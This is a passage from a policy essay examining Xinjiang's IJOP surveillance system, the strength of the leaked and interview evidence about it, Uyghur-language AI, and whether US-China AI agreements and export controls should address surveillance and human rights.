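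People as well as software decided whom to detain. In mid-2019 an official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that each locality had received quotas for arrests. To fill them, officials began detaining people more or less at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, worn out by the number of alerts, they asked leading questions to close cases quickly. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, political orders determined how many people went to the camps, and the IJOP supplied many of the names.

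### How much the leaks and interviews prove

Human Rights Watch studied a version of the police app published on 20 November 2017. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app so the researchers could read its code and recreate many of its screens. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers. The study is therefore strong evidence of what the police told officials to collect and which circumstances produced an alert, but it can't show how often each alert occurred or how many people officials detained as a result. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the system, did not answer the researchers' letter.

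The Aksu list records what happened to actual people, which the app could not show. It is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees that an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent to Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, in late 2018. It gives each person's date of detention, the reason for it, and the IJOP batch their name came from. About half of the detainees are women. The reasons include wearing a veil, using file-sharing software, travelling to Turkey and being a young person officials considered untrustworthy. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and later letting his wife wear a veil.

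About 10% of the detentions are listed as being for terrorism or extremism, but none of those entries includes an allegation that the detainee committed or planned violence. Roughly four in five of these people were detained because a relative had downloaded forbidden material or been detained for terrorism or extremism.

The list is very probably genuine. The checks on it were thorough, though some proved little. Uyghurs living abroad identified 18 names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch found 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly in accounts that seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for 20 people with listed crimes in a database of published court verdicts found nothing, but the database is far from complete. The source of the list had also supplied recordings whose embedded coordinates matched a known camp. The list's main weakness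 is that it includes only people in detention, so it cannot show how many others the IJOP flagged but officials left alone. It also covers only part of one prefecture.

The UN human rights office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detainees or had worked in detention facilities since 2016. It also examined Chinese laws, statistics and court decisions, and used leaked files only where other information supported them. In March 2021 it asked Beijing for specific data but received no formal response.

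OHCHR's assessment, often cited as independent confirmation of the surveillance, is only partly independent. Its interviews provide new evidence about checkpoints, home visits and confiscated passports. One person described a road journey that had grown from two and a half hours to nine. But its account of the IJOP relies on the study of the police app and on leaked documents that journalists had already published. It is accordingly cautious, writing that the documents "suggest key elements" of a pattern of invasive electronic surveillance. It is much firmer about detention. RTHK's *China dismisses UN's report on Xinjiang as 'lies'* (2022) quotes the assessment's best-known finding, that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may constitute crimes against humanity.

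### Software that guesses ethnicity

Uyghur face detection estimates from a person's features whether they are Uyghur, whereas ordinary face recognition checks whether two pictures show the same person. Healy (2021), in testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, describes it as a system trained specifically to detect Uyghurs. The police can use it on a stranger who appears in no database.

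Software that recognizes Uyghur faces is probably more useful to police outside Xinjiang than inside it. In a city with almost no Uyghurs, it picks out a few people to watch, while in Aksu, where many people are Uyghur, it would raise alerts constantly. The New York Times reported in April 2019, drawing partly on procurement documents, that police departments in other parts of China were seeking the technology. Such documents are good evidence of what the police wanted to buy but little evidence of how well the software worked, and a program that guesses ethnicity from a face will misidentify some people.

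The evidence linking ethnicity detection to the IJOP is weaker. Kondi (2026), in *Hardwired Repression*, lists looking Uyghur among the system's triggers, but its footnote cites the 2019 app study and an older leak. In the app study, Human Rights Watch found that most behaviours the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. The app contained code from Face++, a Chinese face recognition company, but the code did not work, and the company denied any connection with the IJOP.

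A neutral rule against foreign contacts can still discriminate in practice, because Uyghurs are much more likely than Han Chinese, the country's majority, to have family in Turkey or Kazakhstan. Officials also enforced the rules unequally. The UN office cites reports that police systematically stopped members of ethnic minorities at checkpoints while others passed through "green channels".

### Language models for Uyghur

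Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could extend surveillance from where people go to what they say. For years the Uyghur language offered some protection, because Chinese censorship software works mainly in Chinese. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), commercial models such as DeepSeek's perform poorly in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, too few to make a specialised model profitable.

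The state is therefore paying to develop models in minority languages. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to work on models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its research aims is a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion, which would collect text, pictures and video from social media, detect their topic and mood, and warn the authorities when a sensitive subject was spreading. The laboratory also wants to analyse posts from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, and Ryan and colleagues note that more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

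The main source for these plans is the laboratory's website, so their purpose is hard to dispute. But a research institute has good reason to exaggerate when it describes its goals to the ministry that funds it, and the study does not show that police in Xinjiang use the platform. The study also notes that Chinese companies were still advertising in 2025 for human censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that the models are not yet good enough.

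The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, produced the study, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it. The study acknowledges that its evidence is partial, but it is less cautious about satellites. It presents one called Xinjiang Jiaotong-01, which can analyse images of the region's highways on board, as part of the surveillance of minorities. A satellite that monitors traffic could be used this way, but the satellite's developers also mention farming and tourism, and the study gives no example of anyone using it to track Uyghurs.

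### Data centres and American hardware

The most recent detailed evidence comes from purchasing records. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang and selected those that mentioned data centres. Kondi describes one of these in detail, a contract that Yanqi Vocational Technical School signed in October 2024 for a "smart campus" costing 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions.

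The contract specifies fifteen face recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify someone in under a fifth of a second. When a student breaks a curfew or tries to enter a forbidden building, the system sends staff an alert with a photograph. Ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards process the images. The cards are gaming models, which American export controls did not cover.

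The face recognition terminals in the school's contract are made by Hikvision, a Chinese company, although C4ADS (2026) counts the hardware as American in its summary of the report. The American products were ordinary computer parts, which a Chinese buyer could probably have replaced with some loss of speed or convenience. Kondi doesn't show that the school passes its records to the police or how many of its students are Uyghur, and warns readers not to generalise from the case. The contract is still valuable because it dates from well after the main leaks and shows how cheap this kind of monitoring has become.

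The same caution applies to the larger data centres. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four in the region and has contracts with the Corps, one of them for medical insurance records. These data centres could also hold police data, but the insurance contract doesn't prove that they do. Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. Their location alone doesn't show that they would be used for surveillance, since cheap energy and cool weather would attract data centres there anyway.

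American companies may have mattered more in earlier years. The Associated Press, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), found that they had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years, selling billions of dollars' worth of technology despite repeated warnings. It reported that they brought "predictive policing" to China, meaning the use of software to analyse data and stop crimes or protests before they happen. If so, the US government is objecting to a surveillance system that American companies helped create.

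### Do police contracts help Chinese AI companies?

Surveillance might also affect the AI contest by giving Chinese companies data that foreign competitors cannot get. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They collected procurement contracts between Chinese public security agencies and face recognition companies, and records of the software each company produced.

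The economists compared police contracts with each other, rather than companies with and without contracts, because the police may choose companies that are already doing well. Some contracts came from agencies with many surveillance cameras, and so with plenty of video for training algorithms, while others came from agencies with few. If contracts helped only by bringing in money and prestige, the number of cameras should make little difference. But companies with contracts from agencies with many cameras went on to develop significantly more commercial software, for customers other than the state, probably because a company can reuse what it learns from police video in a product for banks or shops.

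*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same economists and Andrew Kao, examines political unrest across China. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more and became more likely to export.

These careful studies make it hard to argue that repression must hold back technology, but they cover face recognition across China, not Xinjiang in particular. They also have little bearing on the most advanced AI of 2026, because language models learn mainly from text and code, and checkpoint footage would do little to improve them. If China gave up this surveillance, some Chinese companies would lose a source of data, but that probably would not decide who leads in AI.

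### Beijing's account

The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism in accordance with the law. The violence it cites was real, although outsiders can't verify its extent. Riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2009, and attackers bombed a market there in 2014. Attacks in other Chinese cities killed scores of people. In a 2019 white paper, the government claimed that the authorities in Xinjiang had broken up 1,588 terrorist gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014. It also says the region has had no terrorist incident since 2016. It described the camps as vocational training centres for people who had committed minor offences.

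Beijing rejected the UN assessment as soon as it appeared. Its mission in Geneva said the document "smears and slanders China" and rested on a presumption of guilt and on lies by hostile forces, according to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster. The mission also attached a 131-page reply. According to Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang*, the reply maintains that Xinjiang's cameras follow international practice and do not target any ethnic group. About three weeks later, Xinjiang officials flew to Geneva and spent nearly two hours listing what they considered mistakes in the assessment before taking three questions, according to the Manila Bulletin.

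The defence of the cameras is partly fair. Many countries film their streets, and Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, including Han Chinese. But neither this defence nor the official figures explain why a phone call from a sister should lead to detention in a camp. Human Rights Watch considers estimates of up to one million people in the camps credible. Even if all 12,995 people arrested were terrorists, they would be a small fraction of that number.

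Beijing's best argument for the surveillance is that there have been no attacks since 2016, and intense policing may have prevented some. However, the government was also detaining people on a huge scale in those years, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the camps. The Aksu list is also evidence against the claim that the system identifies terrorists precisely, because about 90% of the people on it were listed for reasons other than terrorism or extremism, even by the officials' own broad definitions.

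### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Much less is known about the system today than about its first three years. Kondi writes that the authorities gradually closed the guarded camps around 2019 and 2020 and turned to coerced labour, which is less visible. If that is right, people flagged by the IJOP may now face different consequences from those Ms. T faced. No leak of comparable quality has revealed which behaviours now trigger an alert, or whether the police still use the same software.

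The legal basis for the surveillance remains. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many problematic laws and policies were still in place in Xinjiang, according to Global Issues' *China* (2024). Beijing's latest white paper, the State Council Information Office's *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025), says that the region continues to fight terrorism in a "law-based and regular manner".

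Newer tools have appeared outside Xinjiang. HRIC (2026), a monthly survey by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes a leaked police platform for tracking foreigners, built for a city near Beijing. The platform had recorded a former China correspondent of the Telegraph, a British newspaper, 78 times at a single intersection. The survey also reports that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, is developing AI that estimates a person's "political risk" from their internet use, location and phone records before they have done anything in public. This would go well beyond the simple rules of 2017. Police technology has spread between Chinese regions before. CETC, which built the IJOP, later built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of another region with a large Muslim population, according to a January 2020 procurement document cited by Human Rights Watch.

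The clearest sign of current practice in Xinjiang is a regulation on state secrets that took effect on 1 March 2026. According to HRIC, it requires the use of AI and big data to monitor information flows, and requires grassroots Communist Party branches to appoint liaison officers. The regulation does not show how much of this officials have managed to do. If it works, it will make it harder for anyone to smuggle out another list like the one from Aksu.

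## Whether shared AI rules should cover surveillance or leave it out

The police system in Xinjiang creates a dilemma for anyone negotiating AI rules with China. Beijing will almost certainly refuse to sign rules that condemn the surveillance of minorities, but rules that leave out this surveillance may seem to excuse it. The Trump administration has avoided the dilemma so far because it has not publicly asked for human rights rules on AI. A later administration would have to face the dilemma if it wanted a stronger agreement or needed Congress to approve one.

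The two governments also use some of the same words to mean different things, so one can read a text as covering surveillance when the other does not.

### What "safe", "controllable" and "misuse" mean

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out what Beijing wants from international AI rules. Much of it could have come from an American document, including its calls for tests based on levels of risk, AI that stays under human control, and an end to bias based on ethnicity or belief. But it never uses the phrase "human rights". The nearest equivalent is respect for "the rights and interests of humanity", which gives an individual Uyghur little to appeal to. On privacy, it opposes the "illegal collection and use of personal information", so the police may still collect whatever Chinese law allows. It also opposes using AI to interfere in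 other countries' "social systems and social order", which might well rule out an American chatbot that told people in Urumqi about the camps.

The later *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also stresses controllability and national sovereignty and omits the phrase "human rights". However, it urges countries to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text that refers repeatedly to human rights law, so Beijing evidently accepts the phrase in a document that nobody enforces.

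China's domestic rules show more clearly what its regulators count as unsafe. Article 4 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bans AI services from producing content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also requires companies to prevent ethnic discrimination. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they could cover a company's chatbot that insulted Uyghurs but not a police force's use of a private model to sort people by ethnicity.

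American documents deal more with what a model could help someone do. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Biden administration's executive order on AI addressed how much a model would add to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offers. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classified them under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category "red lines", which Siddiqui and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. But drafters of a Chinese safety standard moved away from convergence by removing chemical and biological weapons, which they had added earlier.

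The table gives the usual meanings. It simplifies, since officials in both countries also use the words loosely.

| Word | Usual American meaning | Usual Chinese meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The system works reliably and does not help people cause serious harm | The same, and it does not produce politically forbidden content |
| Controllable | People can correct the system or switch it off | The same, and China does not depend on foreigners for it |
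| Misuse | Harmful use by anyone, including a government | Harmful use by terrorists, extremists, criminals or hostile foreigners |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the confusion. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, notes that Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, and warns that such terms can refer to protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry and security against foreign threats.

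### A promise to prevent misuse

In China's account of the September 2026 summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Both governments could easily sign a statement with that wording.

If the United States and China signed an agreement against AI misuse, they would probably disagree about what counted as misuse. Suppose police in Aksu use software to flag people who receive calls from abroad, and a Uyghur student uses a chatbot to translate a banned religious text and sends it to friends. An American official would probably call the police's actions misuse and the student's free speech. A Chinese official would probably see the flagging as counter-terrorism and the translation as misuse. Beijing's 2023 initiative refers to misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces" and organised criminals, and under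 a regulation in Xinjiang even face-covering veils count as a sign of extremism.

In its 2025 plan, Beijing proposed systems for tracing the use of AI services to prevent misuse. If it asked an American company to identify the student and Washington refused, Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking the agreement. Kimmel describes a similar failure of a 2015 agreement, in which the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hackers "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

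The US and Chinese governments seem to mean roughly the same thing by "human control", but the IJOP already satisfies that requirement. *China's Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues that the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs published, says the police's tools often flag people with no human decision-maker involved. This may be true of the alerts, but officials investigated the people flagged and decided whom to send to the camps, so a rule requiring a person to make those decisions would have changed nothing.

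### Why human rights wording has had little effect

On an ordinary reading, the human rights wording in the March 2024 UN resolution covers the IJOP. Beijing was able to co-sponsor the resolution anyway because it claims to respect human rights in Xinjiang. Its 2019 white paper defending the camps is titled *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*.

To constrain the police, shared rules would therefore have to name a specific practice, such as detaining people without trial because software flagged them, or provide for somebody to judge whether a government had complied, and Beijing would resist either.

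The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, went further by opening a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and give people a way to complain when that use violates their rights. Though not a member of the Council, the United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it under Biden. China took no part in the negotiations.

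Even this convention lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. Beijing would surely claim the exemption for its surveillance in Xinjiang. Democracies probably wanted it to keep their own intelligence agencies outside the treaty. A US–China agreement that left surveillance out would therefore be less unusual than it sounds.

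### The complicity argument

The complicity argument is that a government that cooperates with Beijing on AI shares responsibility for how Beijing uses the technology. Three premises can support it:

1. An agreement gives the Chinese government legitimacy.
2. Shared safety methods help it to censor and monitor people.
3. Washington has to keep silent about Xinjiang to get talks at all.

Any one of them could make cooperation wrong, or at least morally costly, so a defender of talks has to answer all three.

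#### Legitimacy

Beijing seems to want recognition as a leader in AI governance. In July 2026 it launched a Shanghai-based AI cooperation body with 29 member countries. HRIC fears that China's growing role could normalise treating censorship as part of AI safety. Kimmel favours talks but lists the wish to look like a "responsible power" among the reasons a government might hold them without intending to achieve much.

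But countries often sign agreements with governments they condemn. Few people took the Paris climate agreement as American approval of China's prisons, and the September 2026 trade terms did not weaken the evidence about the camps. Beijing already has its own forum in Shanghai, so it does not need American approval to claim leadership.

How much legitimacy an agreement confers probably depends on its form. An incident channel implies practically no approval, but common testing standards would imply much more if they incorporated China's own tests. HRIC cites a July 2026 study by two research groups that found Chinese technical standards increasingly treat departures from the Communist Party's account of events as a safety risk. If American officials recognised a certificate based on such a standard, they would be accepting political obedience as a measure of safety. They could avoid this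 by recognising only particular tests, such as those that check whether a model helps with weapons.

#### Shared methods

The second premise has a sound technical basis. Developers usually train a chatbot by showing it examples of good answers, scoring its attempts, and adjusting it to favour answers that score well. The procedure is the same whether the scorers reward a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas or a refusal to discuss the camps in Xinjiang.

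Chinese law requires developers to use the same kind of training for political control as for safety. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a company that discovers illegal content must correct the model with "model optimization training", among other steps. Illegal content includes incitement to separatism.

In the Inter Press Service interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about abuses in Xinjiang. The model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements". Human Rights in China tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It would not assess Xi but gave a detailed assessment of Trump.

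Some safety methods are much more useful to a censor or a police force than others.

| Method | Use for safety | Possible use for repression |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse requests | Blocks instructions for making weapons | Blocks discussion of the camps |
| Monitoring users' conversations | Finds people who are planning attacks | Finds people who criticise the government |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Shows whether a model could help make a pathogen | Little |
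| Protecting a model's files from theft | Stops criminals from copying the model | Little |

The main objection is that China does not need American help with any of this. Researchers have published the basic methods, and the Alibaba and Moonshot models show that Chinese companies can use them. American officials have also been reluctant to help. Before the Geneva talks in 2024, one ruled out "any form of technical collaboration", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The exchange that Bessent proposed in November 2026 concerns evaluating and testing models, which is one of the safer subjects, provided that officials confine it to dangerous capabilities.

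Political restrictions can also spread without any agreement between governments. HRIC describes a study of ten leading models, some from outside China, by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. Keeping American researchers away from Chinese ones would not have prevented this difference.

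The argument that shared safety methods could aid repression is strongest for methods that nobody has yet perfected. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, which is a problem for both safety researchers and censors. If an American laboratory found a way to make models obey almost without exception, sharing it could prevent accidents in China but also close the gaps that let Chinese users read about forbidden subjects. Sharing better tools for monitoring conversations poses the same problem, particularly for Uyghur, which Chinese software handles poorly. An agreement could exclude both and still cover the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks.

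#### Silence as the price of talks

The third premise can be compared with the public record of the meetings that dealt with AI.

| Meeting | Public record on Xinjiang or repression | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | Biden raised abuses in Xinjiang, according to the White House | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024, Geneva | American officials complained of "misuse" without defining it | No further talks under Biden |
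| May 2026, Beijing | Official statements did not mention human rights | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump says he raised political prisoners; there is no sign that he mentioned Uyghurs | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | China's account does not mention Xinjiang | Understanding on military decisions, announced by Washington |

At their 2023 meeting, Biden complained to Xi about Xinjiang, and Xi agreed to AI talks the same day. This is the best evidence against the premise that China will cooperate on AI only if the United States stays silent about Xinjiang, though Beijing might ask for more in return for a stronger agreement.

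The undefined complaint at Geneva was probably not mainly about Xinjiang. The day before the meeting, American officials described their worries as a matter of American and allied security, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). The list of Chinese ministries in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also suggests that policing was not a main subject. It includes the internet regulator, which handles censorship, but not the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. The list may be incomplete, and someone may have mentioned Xinjiang, but neither government has said so.

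Trump has been quieter than Biden about the Uyghurs. Official statements after the May 2026 summit did not mention human rights, according to Prokerala's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. Before the September summit, the White House would not say whether Trump planned to raise the treatment of Uyghurs. Afterwards, when reporters asked about Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong publisher, and Min Zin, an American scholar, Trump said he had discussed political prisoners. AsiaOne's *Trump says he discussed release of political prisoners with Xi* (2026) notes that he has "largely avoided" talking about Uyghurs.

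Trump's first administration was more outspoken. In an October 2019 speech, reproduced by the University of Southern California, Vice-President Mike Pence listed China's "construction of a surveillance state" among the policies most harmful to American interests and values. The two countries still signed a trade deal three months later. But Trump told Axios in 2020 that he had held off sanctions on Chinese officials over the camps because he was in the middle of that deal. This supports a narrower version of the premise, that a president avoids punishing Beijing while he wants something from it.

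The United States kept quiet about Xinjiang for the sake of trade in 2020, and probably did so again in 2026. There is no published account of Beijing demanding this silence in return for AI talks, and Trump may have needed no persuading. If the silence was meant to secure progress on AI, it achieved little. David Sacks, the Council on Foreign Relations' fellow for Asia studies, judges in *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the September meeting made no headway in regulating the technology.

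Biden raised Xinjiang as one complaint among many at a wide-ranging summit. Putting AI-enabled repression on the agenda of the AI talks themselves would be harder, and nobody appears to have tried it. Biden's experience therefore does not show how Beijing would react to a surveillance clause in an AI agreement.

### What Uyghur organisations have asked for

Uyghur organisations have mostly campaigned for limits on technology and for the release of prisoners. None appears to have taken a public position on whether Washington should hold AI talks with Beijing, so neither supporters nor opponents of the talks can claim to speak for them.

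The report by Cota and colleagues calls for governments to restrict technologies used in mass surveillance and to ensure that Western products are not "complicit in crimes against humanity". Its criticism concerns computing services, hardware and expertise. Campaign for Uyghurs published the report, but students at an American university wrote it, so it is not a formal statement by the group. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, another group based in Washington, has campaigned for sanctions on the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

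These demands are compatible with an incident channel, which transfers no technology, but they would be harder to reconcile with joint research on monitoring or controlling AI models.

Rushan Abbas, who founded Campaign for Uyghurs, has a sister, Gulshan, who has been in prison in China for nearly eight years. Before the May 2026 summit, both houses of Congress passed resolutions urging Trump to seek the release of six detainees, including Gulshan. In a newspaper article, Abbas urged him to "look a dictator in the eye" and insist on her sister's return, which he could do only by holding talks. IANS reported that the meetings brought no immediate progress for the Uyghurs.

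A boycott of AI talks would therefore not obviously serve these groups' stated aims, but an American president who holds the talks and never mentions the prisoners does not serve them either.

### China's charge of double standards

Beijing usually answers American criticism by saying that Washington applies its principles selectively. In the 2023 initiative, Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines" to stop other countries from developing AI. Kimmel mentions a more recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials also often bring up Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

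The charge has a good deal of truth. Ryan names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the most significant buyers of Chinese surveillance systems. In 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of advanced AI chips to companies in both countries. American companies also sold much of the technology behind China's own system. Among prisoners, Trump has focused on Americans and a famous publisher, not on the far larger number of imprisoned Uyghurs.

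But inconsistency does not make the accusation false. The phone records the American agency collected were much like the ones that led police to Ms. T in Aksu. In the United States, newspapers exposed the programme, an appeals court ruled it unlawful, and Congress ended it in 2015. The government did not send Americans to camps because a sister had called from abroad. Xinjiang lacks the courts and newspapers that could have stopped the IJOP, and that matters more than whether a government collects phone records.

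The charge is awkward for American negotiators because a credible rule on surveillance would have to bind both countries. Beijing's refusal would be the most visible obstacle to such a rule, but American intelligence agencies would probably also resist one that limited their own programmes.

### The Helsinki comparison

Defenders of talks can point out that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while condemning its treatment of dissidents. Their best example is the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, a non-binding agreement between the two superpowers and 33 other states. The Soviet Union accepted commitments on human rights and on contact between people in East and West to get the other signatories to treat Europe's post-war borders as inviolable.

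The promises gave Soviet citizens something to quote. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and similar groups followed elsewhere. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. American criticism annoyed Moscow, but the negotiators carried on, and President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979 while Orlov was still a prisoner. Carter set the treaty aside in 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan rather than Orlov's imprisonment.

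This is a good answer to the claim that a government must choose between limiting dangerous technology and defending human rights. It also answers part of the legitimacy premise, since few people now think SALT II excused the Soviet labour camps.

The comparison fails in other ways. Moscow accepted the human rights clauses because it got something it badly wanted. For Beijing, the nearest equivalent would be for Washington to accept that Taiwan is part of China, which it will not do. A smaller concession, such as easier access to chips, might strengthen the surveillance that the AI rules were meant to restrain.

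Missiles also had no use in policing. The arms negotiators could leave the treatment of dissidents to other diplomats because nothing they shared about warheads would help a government arrest anyone. AI safety officials can't assume the same about what they share, at least when it includes methods for controlling models and monitoring users.

Orlov's group depended on some freedom, too. Its members could meet, type reports and pass them to Western journalists in Moscow, even though most later went to prison or into exile. A Uyghur who tried this in Aksu would first have to evade the phone checks and cameras. Pressure would have to come from Uyghurs abroad and foreign governments, who would have less evidence to draw on.

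The Cold War record therefore supports keeping human rights out of an AI text only if someone presses the subject elsewhere. Biden did so in 2023, but the American president has mostly not done so in 2026. Leaving human rights out of the text now would therefore follow only the part of the precedent that suits Beijing.

### Agreeing only on catastrophic risks

The most practical way around the dilemma is an agreement limited to dangers that both governments fear, as Kimmel argues. He thinks the two countries will never agree on censorship, and that Washington should counter it by spreading American AI abroad. In his poll, the topics that scored highest on value and feasibility combined included AI's possible help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and dangers from non-state groups. Siddiqui and colleagues also found fairly strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, although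 American documents discuss them more.

Discussing non-state groups could bring Xinjiang back into the discussion. Beijing blames the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a militant Uyghur group, for attacks in the region. The United States took the group off one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. If the two governments promised to keep AI away from terrorists, they would soon disagree about who the terrorists were, and Beijing might ask for information about Uyghurs abroad.

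Negotiators could avoid this by writing rules about dangerous acts instead of dangerous people. A promise to stop models from helping anyone make a pathogen applies equally to a militant, a criminal and a student. It does not require either government to take a position on separatism, and it gives neither a reason to ask for the names of people who have only expressed an opinion. The same approach works for attacks on power grids.

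Such an agreement would still do nothing for people already under surveillance, and officials who valued it might become reluctant to offend Beijing about anything else. Deciding what counts as "catastrophic" also involves a value judgment. Some philosophers, including Toby Ord, count a lasting dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside human extinction, and AI that let a government detect all dissent could help to create one. An agreement that covered engineered pathogens but not permanent repression would include only the dangers that Washington and Beijing can agree on, rather than all the worst outcomes.

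Despite these costs, there is a case for leaving surveillance out. A pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would endanger Uyghurs along with everyone else, and refusing to discuss those dangers would not free any prisoners. The case is strongest for incident channels and tests of dangerous capabilities, which give Beijing little it could use against its own people. It is weaker for joint work on controlling models, which could help censors.

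Leaving human rights out might make Beijing more willing to sign a treaty, but it could also make Senate approval harder. An informal arrangement needs no vote, but a treaty containing verified limits would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The May resolutions on prisoners show that members of Congress are still concerned about Xinjiang. Some senators might vote against a treaty that ignored it, and others who distrusted China for different reasons could use the omission as an argument against the treaty.

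## Sanctions and export controls on the companies a joint system would need

US export law restricts what Americans can share with several Chinese AI companies because of China's conduct in Xinjiang. Broader controls on chips followed in 2022, partly because of fears about China's military, which would do much of its fighting around Taiwan if war came. The two governments can still talk under these measures, but some forms of joint AI governance would require American companies or testers to send things to Chinese ones, which can now be illegal without a licence.

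### The Xinjiang listings of October 2019

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations that October. Twenty were government bodies, nearly all of them police bureaus in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which specialises in speech (WorldECR, 2019).

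Commerce found that the companies were "enabling activities contrary to the foreign policy interests of the United States", according to *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those activities were abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. A promise to build AI safely would not address the complaint, because Commerce did not accuse the companies of building unsafe AI.

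Sending a listed organisation anything covered by American export law requires a licence, and EY's *US Bureau of Industry and Security adds 28 Chinese entities* (2019) explains that officials would presume against granting one. The law covers goods, software and unpublished technical information, but not information that anyone can read. It also applies to foreign sellers of American products. The table applies these rules to what joint testing might involve.

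| Activity | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|
| Meeting the company's staff | Allowed, if nobody passes on controlled technology |
| Publishing research or a test that the company then uses | Allowed |
| Working with the company in a standards body | Mostly allowed, under a special exemption |
| Examining a model that the company has put online for anyone to download | Allowed |
| Sending the company unpublished test software | Needs a licence |
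| Giving it unpublished advice on how to fix a dangerous model | Needs a licence |
| Sending it advanced chips | Needs a licence, which officials would probably refuse |

After Commerce listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, American engineers could not tell whether a technical comment at a standards body meeting that Huawei attended counted as an export, and some companies stopped contributing. Commerce responded with an exemption for standards work involving Huawei in 2020 and extended it to other listed organisations in 2022, though only for less sensitive technology.

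Universities were cautious too. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) warned them within days that the new restrictions could affect their research, and WorldECR reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime. A listing did not prevent the two from publishing research together, but a university lawyer has little to gain by approving a project that might break the law.

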